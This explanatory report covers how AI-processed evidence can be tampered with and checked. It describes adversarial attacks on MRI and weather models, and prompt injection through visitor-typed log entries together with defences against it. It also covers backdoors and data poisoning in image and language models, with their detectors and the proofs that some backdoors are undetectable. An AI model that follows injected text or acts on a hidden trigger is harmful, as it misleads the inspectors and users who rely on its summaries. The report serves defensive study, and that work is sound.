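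*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* reopened the dispute in 2026 with a more targeted attack. Earlier studies mostly tried to make the whole image as wrong as possible. The researchers in this study drew a short white line on a finished scan, then searched for a change to the measurement that would make the network add that line and alter nothing else. They tried this on two widely used networks with knee and brain scans. On average, the change altered a basic reconstruction of the input by 1 or 2 per cent, but the networks' output by 10 to 76 per cent, depending on the network and the type of scan. The distortion often spread well beyond the line. In brain scans it tended to look like folds that weren't there, and in knees it could change the shape of the joint.

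The same researchers then tried to detect the altered scans. They also reconstructed each scan with a classical method and measured how much the two images differed, expecting a larger difference when the network's image contained false details. The scores for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely, so here too a score for the whole image was a poor guide to false details.

These results show that someone with access to the measurement and the network can insert a chosen detail. The paper also concludes that such errors may arise spontaneously from noise, but its experiments don't test this. Genzel and colleagues did test random noise and found all their networks remarkably robust to it. Training may explain some of the disagreement, because Genzel and colleagues trained their own networks with added noise, while the 2026 study used ready-made ones. The 2026 paper says that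 the field has reached no consensus.

For a hospital, the dispute is mainly about accidents. Darestani and colleagues point out that an MRI scanner is a closed system with no obvious attacker. They study the worst case because a failing coil or a restless patient also disturbs the measurement. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a clinical review, recommends similar caution with trained and conventional methods of speeding up a scan. The inspector can't assume there is no attacker, because one party in the hall may benefit from a wrong picture.

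### A storm that the instruments did not measure

Weather forecasting relies on an open system of land stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and nearly a hundred satellites, which belong to countries that don't all trust one another. A process called assimilation combines their readings with the previous short-range forecast to produce a snapshot of the atmosphere on a global grid. GenCast, a forecasting model from Google, takes two successive snapshots and predicts the next one, then uses its predictions as input to forecast further ahead.

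Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, searched for small changes to the two snapshots that would make GenCast predict extreme weather at a chosen place two days later. They picked 100 large towns and cities at random and a date in 2022 for each. On average, they could produce a false forecast of extreme wind or heat by adding noise equal to about 0.08 per cent of the standard deviation, or typical size, of the errors already in the data, and a false forecast of extreme rain with less than 0.05 per cent. With 0.25 per cent, the most they allowed, they could raise the forecast wind speed by 111 kilometres an hour and the temperature by nearly 25 °C.

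The attack spreads noise over the whole grid of more than five million values. The abstract describes this as changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, but that percentage measures how much noise the attack adds, not how many readings it alters. No single value looks wrong, but the model adds up many small shifts in a harmful direction. The 10,000-pixel detector fails in the same way.

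The attack could also hide real storms. Imgrund and colleagues removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, from GenCast's forecast. The altered forecast plausibly showed the storm losing its rain over the sea. They also moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. A statistical test for extra noise detected only about 3 per cent of the false wind and heat forecasts and 0.2 per cent of the false rain forecasts, even though the researchers assumed the defender knew the exact normal noise level.

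A real attacker would face obstacles that were absent from the experiment. The researchers changed the finished grid, while someone who controls a satellite can change only that satellite's readings before assimilation combines them with all the others. They argue that their noise limit is lower than the influence of an average satellite, but they didn't run an attack through a working assimilation system. The attacker must also keep the deception going as new data arrive and the forecast updates. Without the model's weights, which are public for GenCast, the attacker would have to work by trial and error, and 1,000 attempts would take about 500 days on a system that forecasts every 12 hours.

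Signatures would stop a stranger from altering readings in transit, but the attacker may be the satellite's own operator, who can sign false readings. Imgrund and colleagues consider checking each forecast of extreme weather against a traditional physics-based model. This would miss any storm the attacker had hidden, because a calm forecast triggers no check. Running both models all the time would reveal disagreements but not which model was wrong, since GenCast sometimes predicts real extremes before the physics-based model does. Using only trusted sources would reduce the danger but make forecasts somewhat less accurate. The researchers recommend delaying large-scale use of models like GenCast unless forecasters can fully trust the data.

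### Training on the worst case

If a model fails on a certain kind of perturbation, an obvious remedy is to train it on that kind. Adversarial training does this by solving two problems, one inside the other:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

To train a model to resist such attacks, an engineer runs an attack on each training picture to find the change that most increases the current model's error. The engineer then adjusts the model's weights so that it gets the altered picture right. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to run again each time, so training takes much more computation. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the standard test for image labeling lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

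The same idea works for faults that no attacker caused. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) looks for the small deviation in a scanner's sampling pattern that would damage the reconstruction most, and then trains the network to cope with it. The deviation doesn't imitate any particular malfunction. The hope is that a network able to handle the worst case will also handle milder faults on an unfamiliar scanner.

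Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will resist attacks. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing, and stronger attacks have broken many defences that once looked sound. A defence can also make the gradient useless, so that the attacker's search fails even though harmful perturbations still exist. *Auto-ART* notes that TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, has this problem under some settings.

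### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for models that assign labels. Suppose the inspectorate replaces the hall's detector with a model that labels each frame "person" or "empty". The software makes many copies of the frame and adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The model labels all the copies, and the software reports the majority label. The added noise is far larger than the perturbations the method protects against, so they have little effect on the majority label.

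Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority label. With two possible labels, no perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function. For p = 0.99 its value is about 2.33, because 99 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

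The proof uses the worst model that fits the known facts. A perturbation δ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. Of all the models that label a share p of the original copies "person", the one whose share falls most under this shift has a straight boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). Because this is the worst case, the result holds for any network, however large or complicated. The inspector can also apply it to a frame that someone may already have altered. If the alteration was shorter than the radius, the original frame would have had the same label.

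The protection costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Noise σ | Certified radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

The radius of 0.58 is small in practice. A change of that length could shift one pixel by just over half the range from black to white, or 10,000 pixels by 0.0058 each. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each gives a length of 1, which is outside the certificate. If the change is spread evenly over a whole frame of two million pixels, each pixel can shift by only about a tenth of one brightness step. Larger pictures tolerate more noise, so engineers can increase the radius by raising σ. But a patterned jacket that covers 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.3 produces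 a change of length 30, about fifty times the radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, a cautious estimate of p at 99.9 per cent confidence is only about 0.993, which would give a radius of 0.62. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that the process usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. At 10,000 runs a frame, the camera's 720 frames a night would need 7.2 million runs. There is also a small chance, usually below 0.1 per cent, that a certificate is wrong. Methods that analyse the network exactly avoid this risk, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) finds that smoothing works better on large models and so far certifies more of their answers.

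Real attacks often do less damage than the certificate allows for. In every test in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a smoothed classifier of network traffic withstood attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because the attack figures count only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The attacks were also designed against a substitute model, so a better-informed attacker might have done more damage.

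A certificate guarantees only that the label would stay the same, so a model that consistently mistakes a crouching person for a shadow can still receive a certificate for the label "empty". The guarantee also covers only the kinds of change it specifies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that process images and text together, but it protects only the image, and only against certain mathematically defined changes. Certifying text in a general way remains an open problem.

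Smoothing doesn't carry over easily to reconstruction, where the output is a picture and there is no majority label to report. Li, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *SMUG* that smoothing a whole MRI reconstruction was ineffective. Building smoothing into the separate steps of a network that refines its picture in stages worked better. A later version, *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023), was more robust to worst-case noise, random noise, and a change in how much of the measurement the scanner records.

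### Logs that outsiders help to write

An attacker may be able to write some of the text that the hall's language model reads. Suppose visitors type their name and purpose into a terminal at the door, which records exactly what they type and signs the entry. In the morning, the model receives the entry along with the inspectorate's instructions to summarise the night. Because both arrive as text in the same channel, the model cannot reliably distinguish evidence from instructions. If a visitor types an instruction and the model follows it as though it came from the inspectorate, the visitor has carried out a prompt injection. The signature remains valid because the entry still matches what the visitor typed.

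Computer security has this problem on a large scale. Companies use language models to sort through logs of network activity, and anyone who connects to a server chooses part of what the log contains, such as the address requested or the name the visitor's browser reports. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how far such text could mislead a model analysing attacks in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, and found that the model's free-text summaries were easier to influence than its labels.

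They then compared some simple defences. Without any, manipulation succeeded in 26.6 per cent of cases on average. Putting each field between tags and telling the model that the contents were untrusted data reduced this to 17.3 per cent. Adding a filter that removed suspicious wording lowered it to 13.2 per cent, and replacing the filter with a fixed set of permitted outputs lowered it to 11.8 per cent. For labels, neither addition improved on the tags alone. The researchers used synthetic logs and one small model, GPT-4o mini, which is well behind the models of late 2026. The order of the defences is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

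Limiting the model to a fixed set of outputs keeps the visitor's words out of the report, but the model can still choose the wrong answer because it has already read the misleading text. Defences therefore have to start when the data arrive, before the model reads them.

Ordinary code, not the model, should record where each piece of text came from. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend that the software around the model label data with their source and trustworthiness as soon as they arrive. Text can contain false claims about its own origin, and a model that has read it may repeat them. The software can identify which entries came from the door sensor and which from the keyboard, and it can store this information where the model cannot change it.

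Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, apply the same separation to cloud computing logs, dividing the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies. They recommend limiting the length of client text, marking its boundaries clearly, and escaping it, which means converting any characters with a special function into plain text. They also want software to group related events using only the provider's fields, so that nobody can join or split events through their choice of name. Their prototype groups events this way but doesn't yet have the other protections, which they consider essential before real use.

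Much of this cleaning doesn't require judging what the data means. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, suggest checking incoming data against its expected format. If a field should contain only yes or no, code can reject a paragraph before it reaches the model. A visitor's name has no such strict format, but a limit of 40 characters leaves much less room for manipulation than a limit of 4,000. The archive should still keep the raw entry, since the inspector would want to know about an attempt to manipulate the summariser.

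Citations make the model's conclusions easier to check. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model name the specific fields behind any finding that an event was harmless, although they didn't test this. If a summary cites the door sensor's entry for 3.10 a.m. as evidence that the door stayed shut, code can check that entry. Code can also reject a finding that rests only on what a visitor typed. Manivannan and Alharthi similarly restrict their reports to fields that the model has retrieved, because a model that has to fill in ten headings with evidence for only six will tend to make up the other four. In ten trial incidents, they could trace every statement to the evidence, but they scored the reports themselves and didn't compare their system with another.

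A summary can lose these labels. If the model condenses a hundred trusted entries and one visitor's note into a paragraph, the paragraph no longer shows which words depend on the note. Treating the whole paragraph as untrusted would be safe, but nearly every summary would then be untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising the two kinds of text separately or recording the source of each claim. The problem is worse when the log describes the conduct of an AI system that wrote some of the entries.

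The most dangerous output is a false all-clear, since nobody looks further after reading one. Pandey and Bhujang would let a model recommend doing nothing only when the evidence is explicit and machine-checkable. In the hall, ordinary code could count the openings recorded by the door sensor and allow the sentence "Nobody entered the hall" only when the count is zero. The language model could still describe the other entries, but no visitor could make it omit a recorded opening.

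## Could the model have been tampered with, and would testing show it?

An intruder who can change only the input has to find a pattern that happens to fool the detector. Someone who can change the detector has an easier job, because they can plant a backdoor that responds to any signal they choose, such as a red bucket or a sticker on a jacket. An inspector who tests the detector before installation may see nothing wrong.

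### Where tampering can enter

Someone could tamper with the storage hall's detector at five points. The training data may include thousands of pictures from the web, where anyone can publish a picture. Somebody with access to the supplier's server could alter or replace the file that holds the weights. Preprocessing code resizes and brightens each frame before the detector runs, and a few extra lines could blur the area around the door. A tampered runtime, meaning the libraries and operating system that execute the model, could discard every box the detector draws. Finally, an update can replace the model after it has passed every test.

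IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme on such attacks from 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, add less obvious routes for tampering, including insiders, badly configured cloud platforms and datasets published under names that resemble trusted ones. They consider it impractical for any one organisation to check all the outside data and models it relies on.

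### How a backdoor works

To plant a backdoor, an attacker can add a chosen signal, called the trigger, to some of the training pictures, change their labels to the answer he wants, and let training run as usual. Training strengthens whatever helps predict the labels, so the model learns the trigger the same way it learns the shape of a person.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains the result as two networks in one. The first recognises objects, and the second detects the trigger and overrides the first when the trigger is present. An attacker usually can't add a second network because the customer specifies the design, but training on poisoned pictures makes a single set of weights do both jobs.

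Gu and colleagues built a classifier for American traffic signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit when the stop sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. On ordinary pictures it lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy. A customer who judged models only by their scores on a private set of test pictures would have accepted this one, because none of those pictures would show the sticker. The backdoor also partly survived when the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs. The new model did 25 per cent worse on average when the sticker was present, so a company that downloads a model and adapts it may inherit a backdoor too.

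### How little poisoned data is enough

Earlier work on language models assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

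The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' training data, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 per cent. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data, a figure from earlier work, they would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents.

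Backdoors can fade, however. Souly and colleagues gave another model a trigger that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The trigger gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and a subtler backdoor may need more poisoned examples.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical attack on a hospital model. An insider adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million, so that the model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. They estimate that such attacks would often go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, partly because the errors would look like familiar inequalities in care and partly because privacy rules make it hard to compare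 patients across hospitals. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so their figure may not apply to models that read scans.

### Backdoors in models that process images

In the hall, the attacker could tamper with the denoiser instead of the detector. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) describes a denoiser that cleans ordinary images correctly but outputs an image chosen by the attacker when the input contains a faint pattern. That image can then fool an untampered classifier or object detector that receives it. An inspectorate that tested only the detector would miss the backdoor.

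In *BadSR*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) planted a similar backdoor in models that sharpen pictures, using only poisoned training data. Such models learn from pairs of blurred and sharp images. In earlier attacks, the poisoned sharp image looked obviously wrong, so anyone cleaning the data might remove it. Guo and colleagues instead altered each sharp image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough for a neural network to detect features of a quite different picture. They point out that most defences were designed for models that assign labels, and that few people have studied defences for sharpening models.

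*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a particular condition of the radio link rather than by anything in the picture. The receiver rebuilds images correctly until the signal passes through a channel with that condition, and then it produces the attacker's picture. The attack requires control of the whole training process, which the supplier of the hall's software might have.

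*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) describes an attack that places an invisible trigger in the coarse variations of brightness across a satellite or aerial image. The attack worked both on models that label a whole scene and on models that label every pixel.

*BadToken* (2025) tested a model that describes chest X-rays in words. The trigger was a mark like the letter L that radiographers commonly use to show the patient's left side. The model added harmful medical advice to 98 per cent of the X-rays with the trigger and 2 per cent of those without it. The researchers used only 50 test images, so 2 per cent means one X-ray. A hospital would probably notice this backdoor quickly because real X-rays often carry such a mark, but a rarer trigger could go unnoticed for years.

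### Why ordinary tests miss rare behaviour

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of all frames and the inspector tests n frames drawn at random. Each frame misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the fault affects one frame in 100,000 and the inspector tests 10,000 frames, the chance of catching it is about 9.5 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector needs about 300,000 frames, as many as the hall's camera records in 416 nights.

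A clean test is reassuring about accidental errors, because a fault that is rare in testing will be about as rare in use. At 720 frames a night, a fault that affects one frame in 100,000 would appear about once in 139 nights. With a backdoor, whoever knows the trigger decides when the fault appears, so a fault that was just as rare in testing can affect every frame on a critical night.

A secret trigger can be so rare that random testing is very unlikely to find it. Suppose the trigger consists of 40 pixels, each slightly lighter or darker than its neighbours in a pattern that only the attacker knows. If each pixel matches by chance half the time, all 40 match in about one frame in a trillion. Even a billion random tests would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the trigger.

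### What current detectors find

Because random tests are so weak, researchers look for traces left by planting the backdoor. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested two standard methods that start from the training pictures. Both record the numbers inside the trained model as it processes each picture. The model labels a poisoned picture based on its trigger, so the picture's internal numbers should differ from those of clean pictures with the same label. Activation clustering splits all the pictures with one label into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains at most 35 per cent of them. The spectral method finds the direction in which the internal numbers vary most and scores each picture by its distance from the average in that direction.

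Tamang used a white square in the corner as the trigger and ran every test five times on small images:

| Training pictures | Share poisoned | Backdoor works | Poisoned pictures that clustering flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Everyday objects | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| Everyday objects | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
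| Everyday objects | 10% | 97.2% | 0% |

In the last row, clustering flagged nothing and the spectral method did little better than chance, probably because so many pictures were poisoned. The object collection has 50,000 training pictures in ten equal classes. Poisoning 10 per cent of them moves 5,000 pictures into a class that already had 5,000, so half of that class is poisoned and neither group is small enough to flag. The class average also falls midway between the two groups, so distance from it no longer separates them. An attacker could exploit this by poisoning more pictures, although heavy poisoning can show up in other ways, such as lower accuracy on ordinary images. At 10 per cent, the X-ray model's accuracy on these fell from 87 to 76 per cent on average.

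The X-ray results also show how few images an attacker may need. One per cent of that training set is about 47 pictures.

An inspectorate will often receive only the finished model, without its training data. The IARPA programme concentrated on this case, and its teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when inspectors have known clean and backdoored models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers to find an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

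Both approaches have trouble with models that nobody has tampered with but that have learned a bad shortcut. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may report a cow whenever there is grass, and a detector may then flag the grass as a trigger. The false alarm can be useful, since an attacker could exploit the shortcut too, but it doesn't show whether anyone planted the shortcut. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models their designers had tuned them on. The programme did not cover language models with more than seven billion weights, a low limit by current standards.

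For language models, Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to get a model to reproduce the poisoned examples it memorised, then searches them for repeated phrases that might be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the step the scanner depends on, getting a model to reproduce its poisoned examples, using a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

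### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape every practical detector, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem. They define a backdoor as a way for a dishonest supplier to train a classifier together with a secret key, then use the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one.

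"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects the hall's frames. The supplier adds a check that treats the least significant digits of some pixel values as a signature on the rest of the frame. The model reverses its answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the honest model. An ordinary frame almost never contains a valid signature, and nobody can produce one without the secret key, so a tester who can only run the model cannot find a frame on which it differs from the honest version. This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who captures a frame with a valid signature can't make another, because each signature fits only its own frame.

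A tester who can read the model's code might spot the signature check. The other main result covers testers who can see everything, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer that computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest supplier draws the numbers gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest one draws gᵢ from a rigged source, so the numbers look random but have a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. A tester would have to solve lattice problems to tell the rigged numbers from honest ones. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on the difficulty of these problems. The proof holds even if the tester has all the weights and training data, and even if the supplier ran the agreed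 training program exactly.

This second theorem does not cover ordinary deep networks. They also start from random numbers, but training changes those numbers many times, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting numbers would survive. The researchers also suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, so the theorem doesn't make the detectors in the previous section useless. But it does mean that passing a test cannot prove in general that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

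A customer who only wants to rent computing power can guard against a rigged network by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the supplier ran the training correctly. This is much harder when the customer also depends on the supplier's expertise to decide how to train the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove a backdoor's effects without finding out whether there is one, much as people wash their hands without knowing whether they carry germs. Its example is a program that adds two numbers, wrapping round at some limit like a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. The u cancels out, so the result should still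 be x + y. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer becomes very small. Rigging the answer for one particular x and y would not help an attacker, because the program would almost never be asked to add that pair.

The method needs a known rule that connects the right answer for one input to the right answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. They also prove it for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. These conditions apply to the task, and the model may be malicious in any way as long as it is accurate on average. A program that converts a sensor's voltage to a temperature along a straight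 line might qualify. Nobody knows of such a rule for recognising people in photographs. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

Randomised smoothing, a seemingly simpler defence, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a frame. The 2022 paper proves that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows how large a change the trigger makes, but a supplier who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. According to the 2024 paper, a malicious supplier can also corrupt the answers for every input near the chosen one, so that all the noisy copies get the wrong label too.

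Teams in the IARPA programme also tried to remove backdoors by retraining models or deleting parts of them. Some methods made the triggers much less effective while preserving accuracy on ordinary inputs, but Reese and colleagues conclude that a user still cannot be certain that the model is clean.

### What a signed model file establishes

Cryptography can at least confirm which model the inspector has. The supplier signs the weights file, just as the camera signs its frames, so the inspectorate can tell before installation if someone swapped the file in transit. This is a practical risk, since Gu and colleagues found that people often obtained ready-made networks in ways that would have let an attacker substitute a backdoored one.

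A supply-chain record for a model can list the datasets, the training code and any earlier model that the supplier adapted, with a signature for each step. If a dataset later turns out to contain poisoned pictures, the inspectorate can look up which of its detectors were trained on it. The inspectorate can also confirm that the file it tested is the one it installed, and require a new test after each update.

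None of this shows that the model is sound. If poisoned pictures entered the dataset before training, the supplier may sign the backdoored file in good faith, and every entry in the record will be accurate. The check also covers only the file on disk. To show that the computer in the hall loaded that file, the inspectorate needs attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running.

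### Testing the whole instrument

Tampering elsewhere in the system can change the result even when the main program is untouched. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, using a gamma-ray detector of a kind that inspectors might use to verify nuclear warheads. A hidden script replaced two standard functions in a common software library while the detector was running. The measuring program was unchanged, so a hash of its source code would have matched the original.

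Their remedy is to test the sensor, electronics and software together. Before handing the equipment to the host, the inspector measures a known radioactive source many times under randomly chosen settings and keeps both the settings and the results secret. When the equipment comes back, the inspector repeats the measurements with the same settings. Radioactive decay is random, so the results never match exactly. For each pair of measurements, Vavrek and colleagues therefore calculated

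χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ),

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in energy channel j before and after, and J is the number of channels, here 1,024. If only chance separates the two measurements, the result is close to 1. A channel that goes from 1,000 counts to 1,100 contributes 100²/2,100, or about 4.8, to the sum.

In one test, the hidden script duplicated 10 per cent of the detected gamma rays, but only between 2 and 3 p.m., when the inspection would take place. A host could then remove 10 per cent of the material from a warhead without changing the reading. Among other settings, the inspector randomly varied the computer's clock between 1 and 4 p.m. Of 100 repeated measurements, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, while none did on untampered equipment.

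In the other test, the script added or removed counts to bring the total close to the expected figure. The random settings changed the true total, so the script made large corrections, which set off the alarm in 70 of 100 measurements. The researchers had to raise the threshold to 4 for this test, probably because the detector's response had drifted with its surroundings. One measurement on untampered equipment still exceeded that threshold. They chose the threshold after looking at untampered results, so the experiment doesn't give a reliable rate of false alarms.

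The sampling formula applies to this method too. If the script is active for one hour out of three, 100 random clock times are practically certain to include one when it is active. If it were active for only one minute, the chance would be about 43 per cent. And if it became active only when it detected plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, tests with the caesium source in this experiment would never trigger it. Vavrek and colleagues suggest using standard uranium and plutonium sources instead, which would make inspections harder to arrange. The host must also be unable to undo the tampering before the second round of tests.

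The experiment did not include a trained model. In the storage hall, an inspector could show the camera a secret series of test scenes under varying light and compare the detector's scores with those recorded before the equipment reached the host. A difference might reveal that the host had changed the camera, the library or the weights. But if the supplier had planted a backdoor before the inspectorate recorded the first scores, both sets would come from the same backdoored model and would match.

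## What does a content credential prove about a processed image?

An inspector who cannot rule out a backdoor by testing can still ask for a record of what happened to each frame. News photographers and phone makers already share a format for such records. A content credential is a signed record, attached to a media file, of the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what anyone has done to it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the format. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the group built on an earlier Adobe initiative and a joint project of the BBC and Microsoft.

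### How a camera builds the record

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses an ordinary photograph as its example. The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as details of the camera and a thumbnail. At least one assertion must record an action. C2PA's guidance for developers explains that this assertion records whether the device created the content or opened an existing file for editing. Another assertion contains a hash of the picture, called a hard binding because it ties the record to that one file.

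The camera then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its secret key, much as the hall's camera signs its frames. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, the technical name for a content credential. The camera stores the manifest inside the image file.

The signer's certificate usually names the company that made the camera or the software, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities that may issue these certificates. Because certificates expire, the camera can also request a timestamp from a timestamping authority to confirm that the signature existed at a certain time. Software that checks credentials, called a validator, can use the timestamp years later to establish that the certificate was still valid when the camera used it.

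Suppose a newspaper crops the photograph. The editing program writes and signs a new manifest that describes the crop and includes a hash of the camera's manifest. The validator can still check that nobody has altered the camera's manifest, but it can't check the camera's hash against the original picture, because the file now contains only the cropped version. Unless the newspaper kept the original, readers have to rely on the program's description of the edit.

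If every check succeeds, the validator displays the history. Under C2PA's guiding principles, validation checks only whether the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. A photograph of a staged event can therefore have a valid credential. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

A missing credential proves even less. Nobody has to attach one, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal. A picture without a credential may be a forgery or a genuine photograph that somebody posted online.

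### What "computational capture" covers

The digital source type matters most for a processed picture. This field records whether the picture came from a camera, an AI model or a combination of the two. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the list of values. In September 2024 it added "computational capture", for photographs in which an algorithm did more than record the signal from the sensor. IPTC's example is a phone merging several pictures taken at different exposures.

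Merging exposures can preserve real information, since each exposure measures light from the scene. But a learned denoiser also does extra processing on the signal, so its output seems to fit the same value in the credential, even where the detail comes from the denoiser's training. The value doesn't identify the algorithm or show which parts of the picture it changed.

If the hall's camera signs a frame only after its denoiser has smoothed away a dim figure, the validator still finds a matching hash, a good signature and a trusted certificate, and it displays "computational capture". Every item in the record is accurate, even though the image no longer shows the figure.

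The credential gives the inspector good evidence of the image's origin and of its integrity since signing, but almost none of its fidelity. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that developers can define their own assertions, so a manufacturer could narrow this gap by having the camera record the version of its denoiser and a hash of the raw frame. If the inspector later obtained the raw frame, they could use the hash to confirm that it was the right one and then compare the two pictures. Without the raw frame, the hash would not help anyone find out what the denoiser had removed.

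### How the Pixel 10 protects its credentials

In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain that the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones attaches a credential to every JPEG photograph, whether or not AI was involved. Google chose this because research found that when websites label only AI pictures, people wrongly conclude that every unlabelled picture was made without AI.

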